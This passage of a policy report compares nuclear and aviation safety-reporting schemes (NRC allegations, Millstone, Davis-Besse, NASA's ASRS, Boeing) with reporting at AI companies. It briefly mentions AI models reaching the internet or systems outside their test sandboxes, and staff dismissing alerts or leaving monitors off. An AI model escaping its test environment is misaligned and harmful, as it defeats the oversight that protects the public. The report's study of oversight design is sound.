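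### The records that would settle the question

AI companies already hold much of the missing information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share with their officers and directors, at least once a quarter, covered employees' reports and the company's responses. Without naming anyone, a company could publish each year how many serious concerns it received, how many led to a change, how many it rejected, and how many delayed a launch.

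Counting only hotline reports would be misleading, because staff raise most technical concerns in meetings, documents and chat messages. An auditor could take a random sample of launches, collect every written safety objection to them and trace what happened to each one. The experts who judge whether management responded reasonably should not know whether an accident followed, so that hindsight doesn't bias them.

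Investigators can also work backwards from accidents, such as the losses of control cited by the California Attorney General. For each one, they could check whether an employee had warned about the weakness and how management replied. This would avoid relying on the cases that angry employees take to the press. But it would miss warnings that prevented accidents, so it could only complement a count of all concerns.

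The figures should also cover what happens to the people who made reports, for at least two years afterward. If they leave or miss promotions more often than colleagues in similar jobs, the company may be punishing them quietly. This is hard to detect when few people have made reports. Suppose 15% of comparable staff leave each year, and 3 of the 10 people who made reports do. That is twice the normal rate, but chance alone would produce at least 3 departures about 18% of the time. If 12 of 40 leave, the rate is the same, but chance alone would produce at least 12 departures only about 1% of the time.

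A single AI company may get fewer than 40 serious reports a year, so an outside body would probably have to pool records from several companies. It would also have to find out why people left, because employees who report a danger may already be unhappy with their employer, and some would have resigned even if management had done everything they asked.

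## What nuclear power shows about reporting to a regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, already collects workers' safety concerns from the whole industry. The NRC says it keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant. If the engineer with the leaking sandbox worked at a reactor, she could talk in person, on site, to a government official who already knew the equipment.

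The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closer than any other regulator to what advocates of external reporting want for AI. It has also failed badly at least twice, at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

### The law that protects nuclear workers

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (*Employee protection* in the U.S. Code) bars employers from penalising workers for reporting an alleged violation of nuclear safety law, refusing to take part in one, or testifying. Congress passed the original version in 1978 because of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called a "strong feeling" that people at nuclear plants should be able to contact the agency without losing their jobs.

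That version did not clearly cover a worker who had told only her manager. One federal appeals court held that she had no protection, but two others disagreed, as did the NRC in *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*. Congress settled the question in 1992 by expressly protecting reports to employers. It also extended the deadline for filing a complaint from 30 days to 180, as the NRC noted when it updated its rules.

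A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor. She has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, which is easier than showing it was the main reason. The employer then loses unless it can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The department can order the employer to reinstate her with back pay and can award damages. It is supposed to investigate within 30 days and decide within 90, but she can take the case to federal court if she has no final decision after a year.

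The NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), lets the agency fine a company or suspend its licence for the same retaliation. The rule also bans any employment or settlement agreement that would discourage a worker from giving the NRC information. A similar rule for AI would have outlawed the clauses that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using in 2024.

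Section 211 also separates the dispute over the worker's treatment from the question of whether the hazard exists. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the worker has filed a complaint, and it may not treat the Department of Labor's rejection of that complaint as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist. The AI industry lacks this separation, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of its safety executive showed.

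Retaliation is still hard to prove, even for the NRC. In 2020 it cited the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, for four violations of its employee protection rules. A panel of the agency's judges ruled for the company on three of them, and in November 2021 the staff withdrew all four, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021).

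### From a phone call to a closed case

The NRC calls a report an allegation. Its handbook, *Management of Allegations* (2024), defines an allegation as a claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity the agency regulates. The person making it doesn't have to meet any standard of proof. Hawkins (2025), an allegation coordinator at the agency, points out in training slides that the person doesn't even have to suspect a violation. The NRC therefore accepts a wider range of reports than section 211 expressly protects.

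Any NRC employee can receive an allegation in person, by phone or by email, and should also recognise one in a newspaper or a social media post. Nobody at the agency may accept information off the record. Staff ask anonymous callers for a way to reach them with further questions.

The allegation then goes to a review board, which can send inspectors, ask for a technical review, refer the matter to another agency or have the Office of Investigations look into deliberate wrongdoing. If the danger is urgent, staff must respond immediately. The agency sends the worker a letter of acknowledgement and periodic updates. When it closes the case, it tells her what it concluded, and she can then object.

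The board can also ask the company for information, and NRC policy is to do so whenever possible and appropriate. This is fast, and the company has the records. But POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, objected in a letter to the agency that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management. A worker who goes to the NRC has probably already tried the company or is afraid of it.

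The NRC also can't promise secrecy in every case. It tries to keep names inside the agency, but it may have to identify a worker who complains of retaliation, because it can hardly ask a company why it demoted her without naming her.

The table draws on the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. An allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns, and the agency calculates the share substantiated by counting concerns rather than allegations.

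| | 2023 | 2024 | 2020–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegations received | 268 | 261 | 170 to 270 a year |
| Reactor concerns substantiated | 26% | 18% | about 22% on average |
| Concerns about other nuclear materials substantiated | 56% | 39% (some still open) | about 47% on average |

Nearly four in five reactor concerns therefore go unsubstantiated, which is worse than in the earlier invented example, where 66% of reports were false. The NRC can cope with this because it receives only about five allegations a week and employs people who can check them. Some of the unsubstantiated concerns may still have been true. For example, one anonymous report of a climate of fear at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois was too vague to evaluate. The percentages don't measure how serious the substantiated concerns were, so we can't tell from them how many accidents the programme has prevented.

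Workers at reactors complained about retaliation more often than about any other subject in 2024. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of that year's retaliation complaints, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the complaints that had passed the initial legal test and closed, 83% closed because the worker declined both mediation and an investigation and withdrew the complaint.

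### Millstone

In 1992, George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, found a problem with how the company's Millstone plant refueled its Unit 1 reactor. During refueling, workers move spent fuel into a deep pool of water, which has to carry away the heat the fuel still gives off. The unit's safety documents assumed that workers would normally move about a third of the fuel and would wait 250 hours after shutdown before starting. In practice, they had been moving all of it, sometimes after only 65 hours. If the pool's cooling system had failed under that load, the water could have boiled.

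The shortcut got the plant running again sooner. Time magazine later reported that Northeast paid about $500,000 for replacement power each day the unit was shut.

Galatis spent about two years trying to get his managers to deal with it. They disputed his analysis and delayed, and he said people at the company harassed him. In 1994 he went to the NRC, where he learned that officials had known about the full offloads for years and done nothing. He and an activist group petitioned the agency in August 1995 to suspend the unit's licence. That December the NRC's inspector general, an internal investigator independent of the agency's management, confirmed that the staff had known about the practice and failed to enforce the licence.

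Time put the story on its cover in March 1996. Unit 1 was already out of service for refuelling and Unit 2 had shut down over another safety problem. Unit 3 shut down at the end of March, and in June the NRC decided that none of the three could restart without a vote of its commissioners.

In October the agency ordered Northeast to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. The order also required an independent organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee how the company carried out the plan. The job went to Little Harbor Consultants, and it included overseeing the company's employee concerns programme, the internal channel for people who did not want to go to their supervisors.

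Before a unit could restart, Northeast had to show that the plant matched its licence documents, and outside engineers had to check the company's review. Northeast also had to convince the commissioners that workers were willing to raise concerns. A reactor with no mechanical faults could therefore, in principle, have stayed shut because its staff were afraid to speak up.

Employees' fear of speaking up is harder to inspect than equipment, so the overseers combined several kinds of evidence. The company surveyed its workforce, while Little Harbor interviewed employees, reviewed how the concerns programme had handled cases and reported to the NRC in public meetings. They wanted to know whether employees would speak up, whether line managers fixed the problems they reported, whether the concerns programme worked for those who used it, and whether executives noticed trouble spots on their own.

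Unit 3 restarted in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 the following year. Northeast retired Unit 1. In December 1997, the NRC fined the company $2.1 million, the agency's largest penalty up to then. By Time's figure, the fine equaled the cost of about four days of replacement power for one unit. The shutdown cost Northeast more than $1 billion, which gave other companies a far stronger reason than the fine did to listen to their engineers.

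This case only partly supports the argument for external reporting. Galatis took a well-documented concern to an expert regulator with every power it needed, and little happened for more than a year. It took the inspector general and the press to change that. But the regulator then kept three reactors shut until the company changed how it treated its staff, which press coverage could not have done.

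### The safety conscious work environment

In May 1996 the NRC published a policy statement on nuclear workers' freedom to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. It came two months after the Time cover but grew out of a review the agency had finished in January 1994. The policy describes what the industry calls a safety conscious work environment, in which managers encourage employees to raise concerns, review them promptly, prioritize them by their importance to safety, resolve them properly, and tell the person who raised them what happened.

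The statement set out expectations and did not create a new legal requirement. Its advice on where to raise a concern was close to the case for internal reporting. The NRC said that a worker should normally go first to her employer, who is best placed to fix the problem, but that she could come to the agency at any time.

The opposite is a chilled work environment, in which groups of workers believe that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. Surveys and interviews test for it with questions about whether employees would report a safety problem to a supervisor, would use the other channels, expect a fair response, and know of anyone who suffered for speaking up. The last question lets a nervous employee describe the climate without admitting to being afraid. But people who are too frightened to report a danger may also be too frightened to answer the questions honestly.

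The NRC therefore also tracks where allegations come from. In 2024 the median plant had three allegations from people on site. The NRC looks more closely at a typical two-unit plant if its count exceeds three times the median, which meant more than nine that year. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20 and Quad Cities had 11.

At Saint Lucie, inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance and other departments. The interviewees felt free to raise concerns, although most hesitated to use the employee concerns programme. In the operations department, however, the NRC concluded after about 75 interviews that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, and that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command. At Quad Cities, focus groups and interviews with 179 people found an adequate climate. A high count shows that something has changed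 at a plant, but finding out what changed requires talking to the staff.

Saint Lucie also provides rare direct evidence that an outside channel can receive complaints that an internal one does not. In 2024, the company's concerns programme received no complaints of retaliation, while the NRC received six, a significant increase. The NRC closed all six without substantiating them, so they may have been unfounded. Even so, a company that relied on its own hotline would not have known that its operators felt they had faced retaliation.

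Follow-up inspections through March 2025 found no new problems with the climate at Saint Lucie. Total allegations about the plant from outside the agency fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Together with the interviews, this drop suggests that the climate improved, though on its own it could have meant that workers had given up on reporting.

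### Davis-Besse

Unlike at Millstone, where an engineer understood the danger and nobody would act, many people at Davis-Besse saw signs of a danger but hardly anyone seems to have understood them.

In March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

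Staff had seen the signs for years. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, they found boric acid deposits on the lid, some coloured by rust. Rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters so often that workers had to replace the filters every few days. Staff recorded these problems in the plant's own reporting system but generally treated each one as a maintenance nuisance, and the plant went back into service without a proper inspection of the metal underneath the deposits.

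Somebody needed to connect the filter problem with the lid and have enough time and authority to insist on an inspection. A hotline would not have helped much, because a technician who thinks he has a filter problem has no reason to call one. Stronger protection against retaliation would not have led him to make that connection either.

Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for cleaning the lid in 2000, said that he had pressed for more time to finish the job, and that the operator, FirstEnergy, later fired him to make him a scapegoat. FirstEnergy said it fired him for poor performance. In 2008 a jury convicted him of helping to mislead the NRC about the condition of the lid. He was the person best placed to give a warning, but he had also signed records that made the problem look solved.

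The regulator did little better. In 2001 NRC staff were worried enough about cracking at plants of this type to draft an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but they then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The inspector general later found that they had done so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost. The reactor stayed shut for two years after workers discovered the cavity.

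### What the regulator needed

Understanding the problem in both cases required technical knowledge. Galatis's argument involved heat loads and cooling times, and an official without an engineering background could only have passed it back to the company. Resident inspectors also know what a normal day at the plant looks like, which a specialist in Washington does not. But Davis-Besse had resident inspectors too, and their presence is of limited use if they, like the plant's staff, come to regard rust in the filters as normal.

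The NRC's power to shut down a reactor gives a company a reason to take an inspector's questions seriously, and the agency rarely has to use it. The agency's lowest performance category requires a reactor to shut down, and none of the country's 95 reactors fell into any of the lowest three categories for 2025, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. Penalties short of a shutdown are more common. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions, its more serious kind, in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

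Workers also need protection when they report a danger that breaks no rule. Section 211 refers to violations, but this limits protection little in practice because nuclear rules cover so much that a serious danger nearly always breaks one of them. For instance, plants must find and correct significant safety problems of any kind, so ignoring one is itself a violation. An AI law that copied the wording of section 211 without the thousands of pages of rules behind it would protect workers far less.

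Finally, the regulator needs oversight. The inspector general exposed the NRC's failures in both cases, but only after the damage or danger was plain. Since 2005, section 211 has also barred the NRC from retaliating against its own employees, which protects an inspector who reports that the agency is ignoring a plant.

These conditions can also weaken over time. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expects to cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. It argued that plants have performed well and that some inspections took a lot of time and found little. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) describes the cuts as part of a reorganisation that the Trump administration was pushing.

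Among the changes is one to the team inspection that looked at Saint Lucie's work climate in June 2024. The commissioners kept the inspection but limited it to once every three years, cut the team by two members and narrowed its scope to how companies correct problems, according to Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Inspectors no longer have to look into obstacles to the "free flow of information," according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The NRC can still send inspectors when allegations pile up, but it will be less likely to find departments where employees are frightened and have not contacted it, which is where an inspector's visit adds most.

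### Where AI differs

The US government does not require a licence to train a frontier model, so no agency can suspend an AI company's licence when its managers ignore a warning. AI companies also have no resident inspectors like the NRC's, so an official who received the engineer's report would probably be seeing the company's systems for the first time. The official would have to negotiate or sue for the access that a nuclear inspector has every day.

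The lack of agreed standards may be the biggest difference. Galatis could point to a document specifying 250 hours and a log recording 65. The engineer can show that traffic left the sandbox, but no standard sets how much unexplained traffic is too much or how long a test may continue before someone explains it. Her manager can therefore call the connections harmless without contradicting any standard, and an inspector could agree with every fact in her report and still not know whether to stop the test.

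It would therefore be a mistake to expect an AI hotline to perform like the NRC's allegation programme. Governments could still invite reports before they write the standards, since some nuclear standards came after the problems they address. Problems at Millstone led the NRC to ask operators across the country to show that their plants matched their design documents. A problem at Davis-Besse led it to order plants of the same type to inspect their reactor lids.

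AI reports could feed into standards in the same way. Suppose engineers at four companies each report that a test continued after a model had reached the internet. None of them can cite a broken rule, and each manager has a plausible explanation. An authority that read all four reports could still see that on-call staff tend to let such tests run, as OpenAI's did on 27 June 2026. It could then require companies to halt any test after an unauthorised connection until someone outside the team has explained the connection, and engineers who later reported a violation could cite that rule.

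This only works if the authority keeps the reports, compares them and has people who can recognise a pattern. It would also have to account for companies whose employees are too frightened to report anything. Nuclear regulators deal with this by interviewing staff. Aviation reporting schemes let people describe near misses in confidence, to encourage more reports.

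## What aviation shows about confidential reporting

American pilots who make a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes their names and tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the hazard. Neither their employer nor the FAA, the regulator that could otherwise suspend their licences, learns who wrote the report. Under a similar scheme for AI, the engineer could describe the leaking sandbox to people who had no power over her company and no stake in its launch date.

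### The crash that led to the scheme

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to *TWA 514's legacy*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots. But no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Internal reporting had worked well within United, but it did not protect TWA's passengers.

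The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. An early form offered protection from discipline to people who reported an incident within five days. But according to NASA's *ASRS*, the FAA soon realised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the body that could punish them, so it asked NASA to take over. NASA had no enforcement role and wanted the reports for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA paid most of the cost.

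### What happens to a report

Anyone may report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Reporters put their name and contact details on an identification strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

The analysts first check each report for crimes and accidents, which the scheme excludes. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. These reports still include names, so a pilot who uses the form to describe a crash gets no confidentiality.

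For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter to ask what happened and why. NASA then returns the identification strip, keeps no copy of it and destroys the original report. It also removes the names of other people and of companies, according to NASA (2017). After that, NASA cannot identify the reporter even if the FAA asks, and the FAA has promised not to ask. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

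Fewer than 20% of reports enter the detailed public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. If a report describes a hazard that could affect other flights, the analysts alert an organisation that can fix it. They issue an Alert Bulletin for urgent hazards and a For Your Information notice for less urgent ones, and they discuss the more important alerts with the FAA every month.

NASA can't order organisations to act on its alerts, but they often do. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives examples from 2023. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. An FAA office found that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction. These are small repairs, and nobody can know whether they prevented a crash.

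### What the reporter gets in return

The reporter gets limited immunity as well as confidentiality. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and reports it to NASA, and the FAA finds out from radar records. The FAA may still find that he broke the rules, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets its conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not have shown that he is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years, and he must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it. The returned strip is time-stamped, so he can prove he met the deadline even though NASA has kept no record of him.

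The immunity is limited. According to the law firm Shackelford, one pilot lost the waiver because the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a ruling that his conduct, though not deliberate, was not "inadvertent". The FAA can't use the report in enforcement, but it can still pursue the violation with evidence it finds elsewhere.

### What the reports can and cannot measure

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it opened. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and NASA issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. More than half of the reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, and only 3% came from mechanics.

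These figures do not show how dangerous flying is. The number of reports depends on two unknowns:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that someone reports.

A hundred reports could therefore mean that people reported half of 200 incidents or a tenth of 1,000. The number of reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but far fewer aircraft were flying because of the pandemic. The FAA warns against using the data to infer trends or distributions. It adds that most reports are not verified, and that some people may report mainly to reduce the consequences of a violation.

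The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because either a rise or a fall can be good news, and people who run reporting schemes tend to interpret both that way. When ASRS reports rose in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports in its own programme fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which serves charter operators, saw encouraging signs that safety measures were working (Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*). Both interpretations could be right, and the foundation did say it would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

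None of this matters much for finding hazards. One report from the United crew could have warned TWA, even if nobody knew how often pilots misunderstood the clearance.

### Company programmes and the law against retaliation

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under an agreement with the FAA and usually the employees' union. Representatives of all three review employees' reports together and decide how to respond, for example by retraining a crew. The FAA limits the penalties for employees who report. The airline knows its own routes and aircraft, so it can often find a better remedy than NASA could.

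NASA points out weaknesses in such programmes. Employees may leave out their own mistakes or a colleague's, and a company may suppress information that could lead to a lawsuit or help a competitor. The company may also keep a useful warning to itself, as United did in 1974 without meaning any harm. Most airlines with such a programme therefore support sending copies of their reports to ASRS.

Neither scheme offers much to a mechanic whose boss wants to fire her for refusing to sign off a repair. She would need AIR21, a federal aviation law from 2000 that forbids airlines and their contractors to retaliate against workers who tell their employer or the federal government about an alleged violation of aviation safety rules. Congress expressly extended this ban to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in 2020. She has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, half the time a nuclear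 worker has.

| | ASRS | Company programme (ASAP) | AIR21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The company, with the FAA and usually a union | The employer or the federal government |
| What the reporter is protected from | FAA fines and licence suspensions | FAA penalties and, usually, company discipline | Retaliation by the employer |
| How the protection works | NASA removes the name and the FAA waives the penalty | The parties agree in advance | The worker brings a claim after the harm |
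| Main gap | No help in a dispute with the employer | The company controls much of the information | Covers alleged violations, not every danger |

AIR21 complaints can also take years to resolve. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina factory, filed a complaint under the law in 2017, alleging that the company had punished him for raising concerns about its 787 aircraft. Boeing denied this. The Department of Labor initially found for Boeing, Barnett appealed, and the case was still open when he died in March 2024.

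### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

In 2015, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, one of its engineers asked in an email whether the new flight-control software, MCAS, was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing kept a design that relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered MCAS before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing maintained that the design had met certification standards, although its chief executive told Congress in 2019 that the company had made mistakes.

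The engineer asked the right question during ordinary design work, where companies say they want staff to raise concerns, but the question apparently went no further. An anonymous hotline would have added little unless someone outside the programme had read the question and had the authority to require a second sensor.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, raised a different problem. In June 2018 he warned the head of the programme that overworked employees were making mistakes under pressure to get back on schedule, and recommended pausing production. Production continued. Boeing later said that it had taken his concerns seriously and that any link between them and the crashes was unfounded. Investigators traced the crashes largely to the design of MCAS, so a pause might not have prevented them. Granting his request could have delayed deliveries, just as granting the OpenAI employees'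 request for monitoring could have delayed launches.

After the second crash, another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, filed an internal complaint that managers had rejected a safety system for the MAX because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. Boeing also began to rebuild its internal reporting channels, and in 2019 it launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports about safety, quality and ethics.

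An expert panel ordered by Congress began examining the results in March 2023. Its final report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Some employees told the panel that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

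The panel found that managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports. An employee's own manager could therefore investigate a complaint she had sent through Speak Up. 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* quotes the panel's conclusion that such conflicts caused "hesitation in reporting safety concerns for fear of retaliation", and that confusion about the company's safety programmes might also discourage reports. Rosenblatt, in *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, adds that employees were not confident that anything would change if they spoke up. The federal employees surveyed in 1981 had also cared more about whether reporting would change anything than about retaliation.

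Boeing's slogan for good communication was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. The Air Current reports that Boeing could not give the panel quantifiable measures of its safety initiatives, which led members to conclude that the company was not actively monitoring whether the initiatives worked. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022, which gave them little financial reason to care about it.

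### The surge in reports after January 2024

On 5 January 2024, before the review panel had finished its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Over the next five months, the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). This was about 28 times the 2023 rate.

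Employees probably took old worries to the FAA because the accident made them seem more urgent, or because they thought someone would now listen. Boeing's factories can't have become 28 times as dangerous in a few months, so the 11 reports in 2023 weren't evidence that the factories had few safety problems.

Internal reports rose as well. Fox Business' *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents* says that use of Boeing's Speak Up channel increased by 500% in early 2024. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives a 220% rise in the yearly volume and says that Boeing trained nearly 160,000 employees to identify and report product hazards. The increase suggests that the channel has become easier to use or that employees trust it more. To know whether it makes aircraft safer, one would also need to know what share of reports led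 to a repair and how long the repairs took.

One of the accusations that year came from Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, who said the company took shortcuts when it joined sections of the 787's fuselage. The FAA began to investigate, while Boeing said it was "fully confident" in the aircraft (Fortune (2024)). In June, the staff of a Senate subcommittee published accounts from other whistleblowers, who said Boeing put speed and cost ahead of quality and did too little to deter retaliation (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024)).

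Boeing accepted part of the criticism, saying it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had "more work to do". The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024)).

Boeing also handled at least one report well that spring. An employee noticed an irregularity in a required test on the 787, and the company found that several people had not completed it. Boeing told the FAA immediately, and the head of the 787 programme thanked the employee in a memo to staff, according to Fortune (2024). The fault lay with workers who had skipped a step, not with a schedule that senior managers had chosen.

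### Which AI problems would suit a confidential scheme

ASRS works best when people have made an honest mistake and everyone wants to avoid repeating it. AI companies make such mistakes too. Under a scheme like ASRS, one of the OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June 2026 could have described the decision without admitting it to a regulator or a reporter. Staff at other companies could then have learned to stop a test in the same situation.

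A confidential reporting scheme would do much less about concealment. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. People who are hiding something rarely report themselves, and the FAA's waiver rightly excludes deliberate acts. The scheme would also have done little for the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring. Executives had already received their warning, and an anonymous summary would have given them no new reason to act. An authority that can demand documents is more useful in that case.

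An AI scheme would therefore mainly collect near misses, such as a model reaching a system outside its test environment, someone forgetting to switch on a monitor, staff dismissing an alert, or a team cutting short a safety test. The form should include questions about what people expected to happen, why they made the choices they did and what stopped the problem, because automatic logs rarely record this information. The host would also need to phone the reporter, because few written accounts of a sandbox failure would be clear on first reading.

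The offer of immunity would have to change for AI engineers. The FAA can offer not to suspend a pilot's licence, but an AI engineer needs no licence and is more likely to fear losing her job or breaching her confidentiality agreement. Her company or the law would therefore have to guarantee that a report to the host was not a breach of contract. The law could also forbid regulators to use the report itself against the company, as long as they could still use the company's logs and emails. Without that exception, a company could protect itself from a lawsuit by encouraging staff to report everything.

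Reporters would also need to see that their reports were useful. Since NASA returns the identification strip, it can't write to a pilot to say that an airport has repainted a sign. Instead, it gives feedback to everyone through a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which is read over 1.5 million times a year. An AI host could publish a similar bulletin that shared the lessons without revealing secrets. If it published nothing, staff would probably conclude that nobody was reading their reports.

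### Existing proposals, and who could run the scheme

Kris Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system based on aviation's. He pointed out that collections of AI incidents depend mostly on press reports, which appear only after something has gone wrong in public. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, argued for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, because each would miss incidents that the others might catch. Also in 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill to create a public database of voluntarily reported AI safety and security incidents, but Congress did not pass it.

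In 2025, the AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a narrower agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could stop a warning from staying inside one company, as United's did. But the companies decide what to share, so an engineer whose manager considers the connections harmless could not submit her report.

The Forum would also be an awkward host for employees' reports, because its members are the employers. An attorney general's office would have the opposite problem, since it can sue the companies. The nearest equivalent of NASA in the United States may be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models and has no power to punish anyone. However, it belongs to the Department of Commerce, and Anthropic's draft bill would let the department seek a court order against a dangerous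 model. If Congress adopted that idea, the centre would look less neutral. A university or a non-profit research institute could run the scheme with public money if the law protected its files from subpoenas and from officials who wanted to read them.

Finding neutral analysts would be difficult too. ASRS can hire retired pilots and controllers, but AI is a young industry with few retired experts, and many former employees still own shares in the companies they left. The host could require its analysts to sell those shares, though at current valuations that would discourage some of the best candidates.

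### Whether so few companies could stay anonymous

NASA can keep an airline anonymous because there are many others it could be. The host of an AI reporting system would cover perhaps five or six frontier developers, so a few technical details could easily identify one of them. If a report mentioned thousands of agents writing to a software repository, most people in the industry would guess the company at once.

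The host could wait until several companies had reported the same problem before it warned anyone, but some warnings would then come late or never. Suppose each of five companies has a 40% chance of producing a report about a certain hazard within a year, independently of the others.

| Companies that must report before the host issues a warning | Chance of a warning within the year |
| --- | --- |
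| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 32% |

Requiring reports from three companies before issuing a warning would suppress about two-thirds of the warnings that a single report could have prompted. It would also have failed in the case that led to ASRS, because only one airline had reported the problem before the crash.

It would be better to warn about the hazard straight away and leave out the story. The host could tell every developer to check whether models under test can write to internal software repositories, without revealing that this had happened anywhere. If it also issued warnings based on published research and its own experiments, readers could not tell whether there had been a report. This works for weaknesses that others can check for themselves, but less well when the lesson is about how people behaved, for example if managers overruled the staff on call, because readers would learn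 little without the story.

Even if the warning were carefully worded, managers at the company where the incident took place would recognise their own repository and could list the few people who had seen the log. The engineer would therefore still need a law like AIR21, and it would have to protect her even if her employer only suspected she had made the report.

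## Do employee reports find what other checks miss?

Nuclear and aviation regulators can count the reports they receive, but they can't tell how many of the reported dangers someone else would have found anyway. Research on corporate fraud comes closer to answering this question, because lawsuits and news coverage often let researchers work out who exposed a fraud and how.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

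In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who first exposed large American corporate frauds. They began with 2,171 class actions from 1996 to 2004 in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. They kept companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed weak cases, such as those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to identify who had first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

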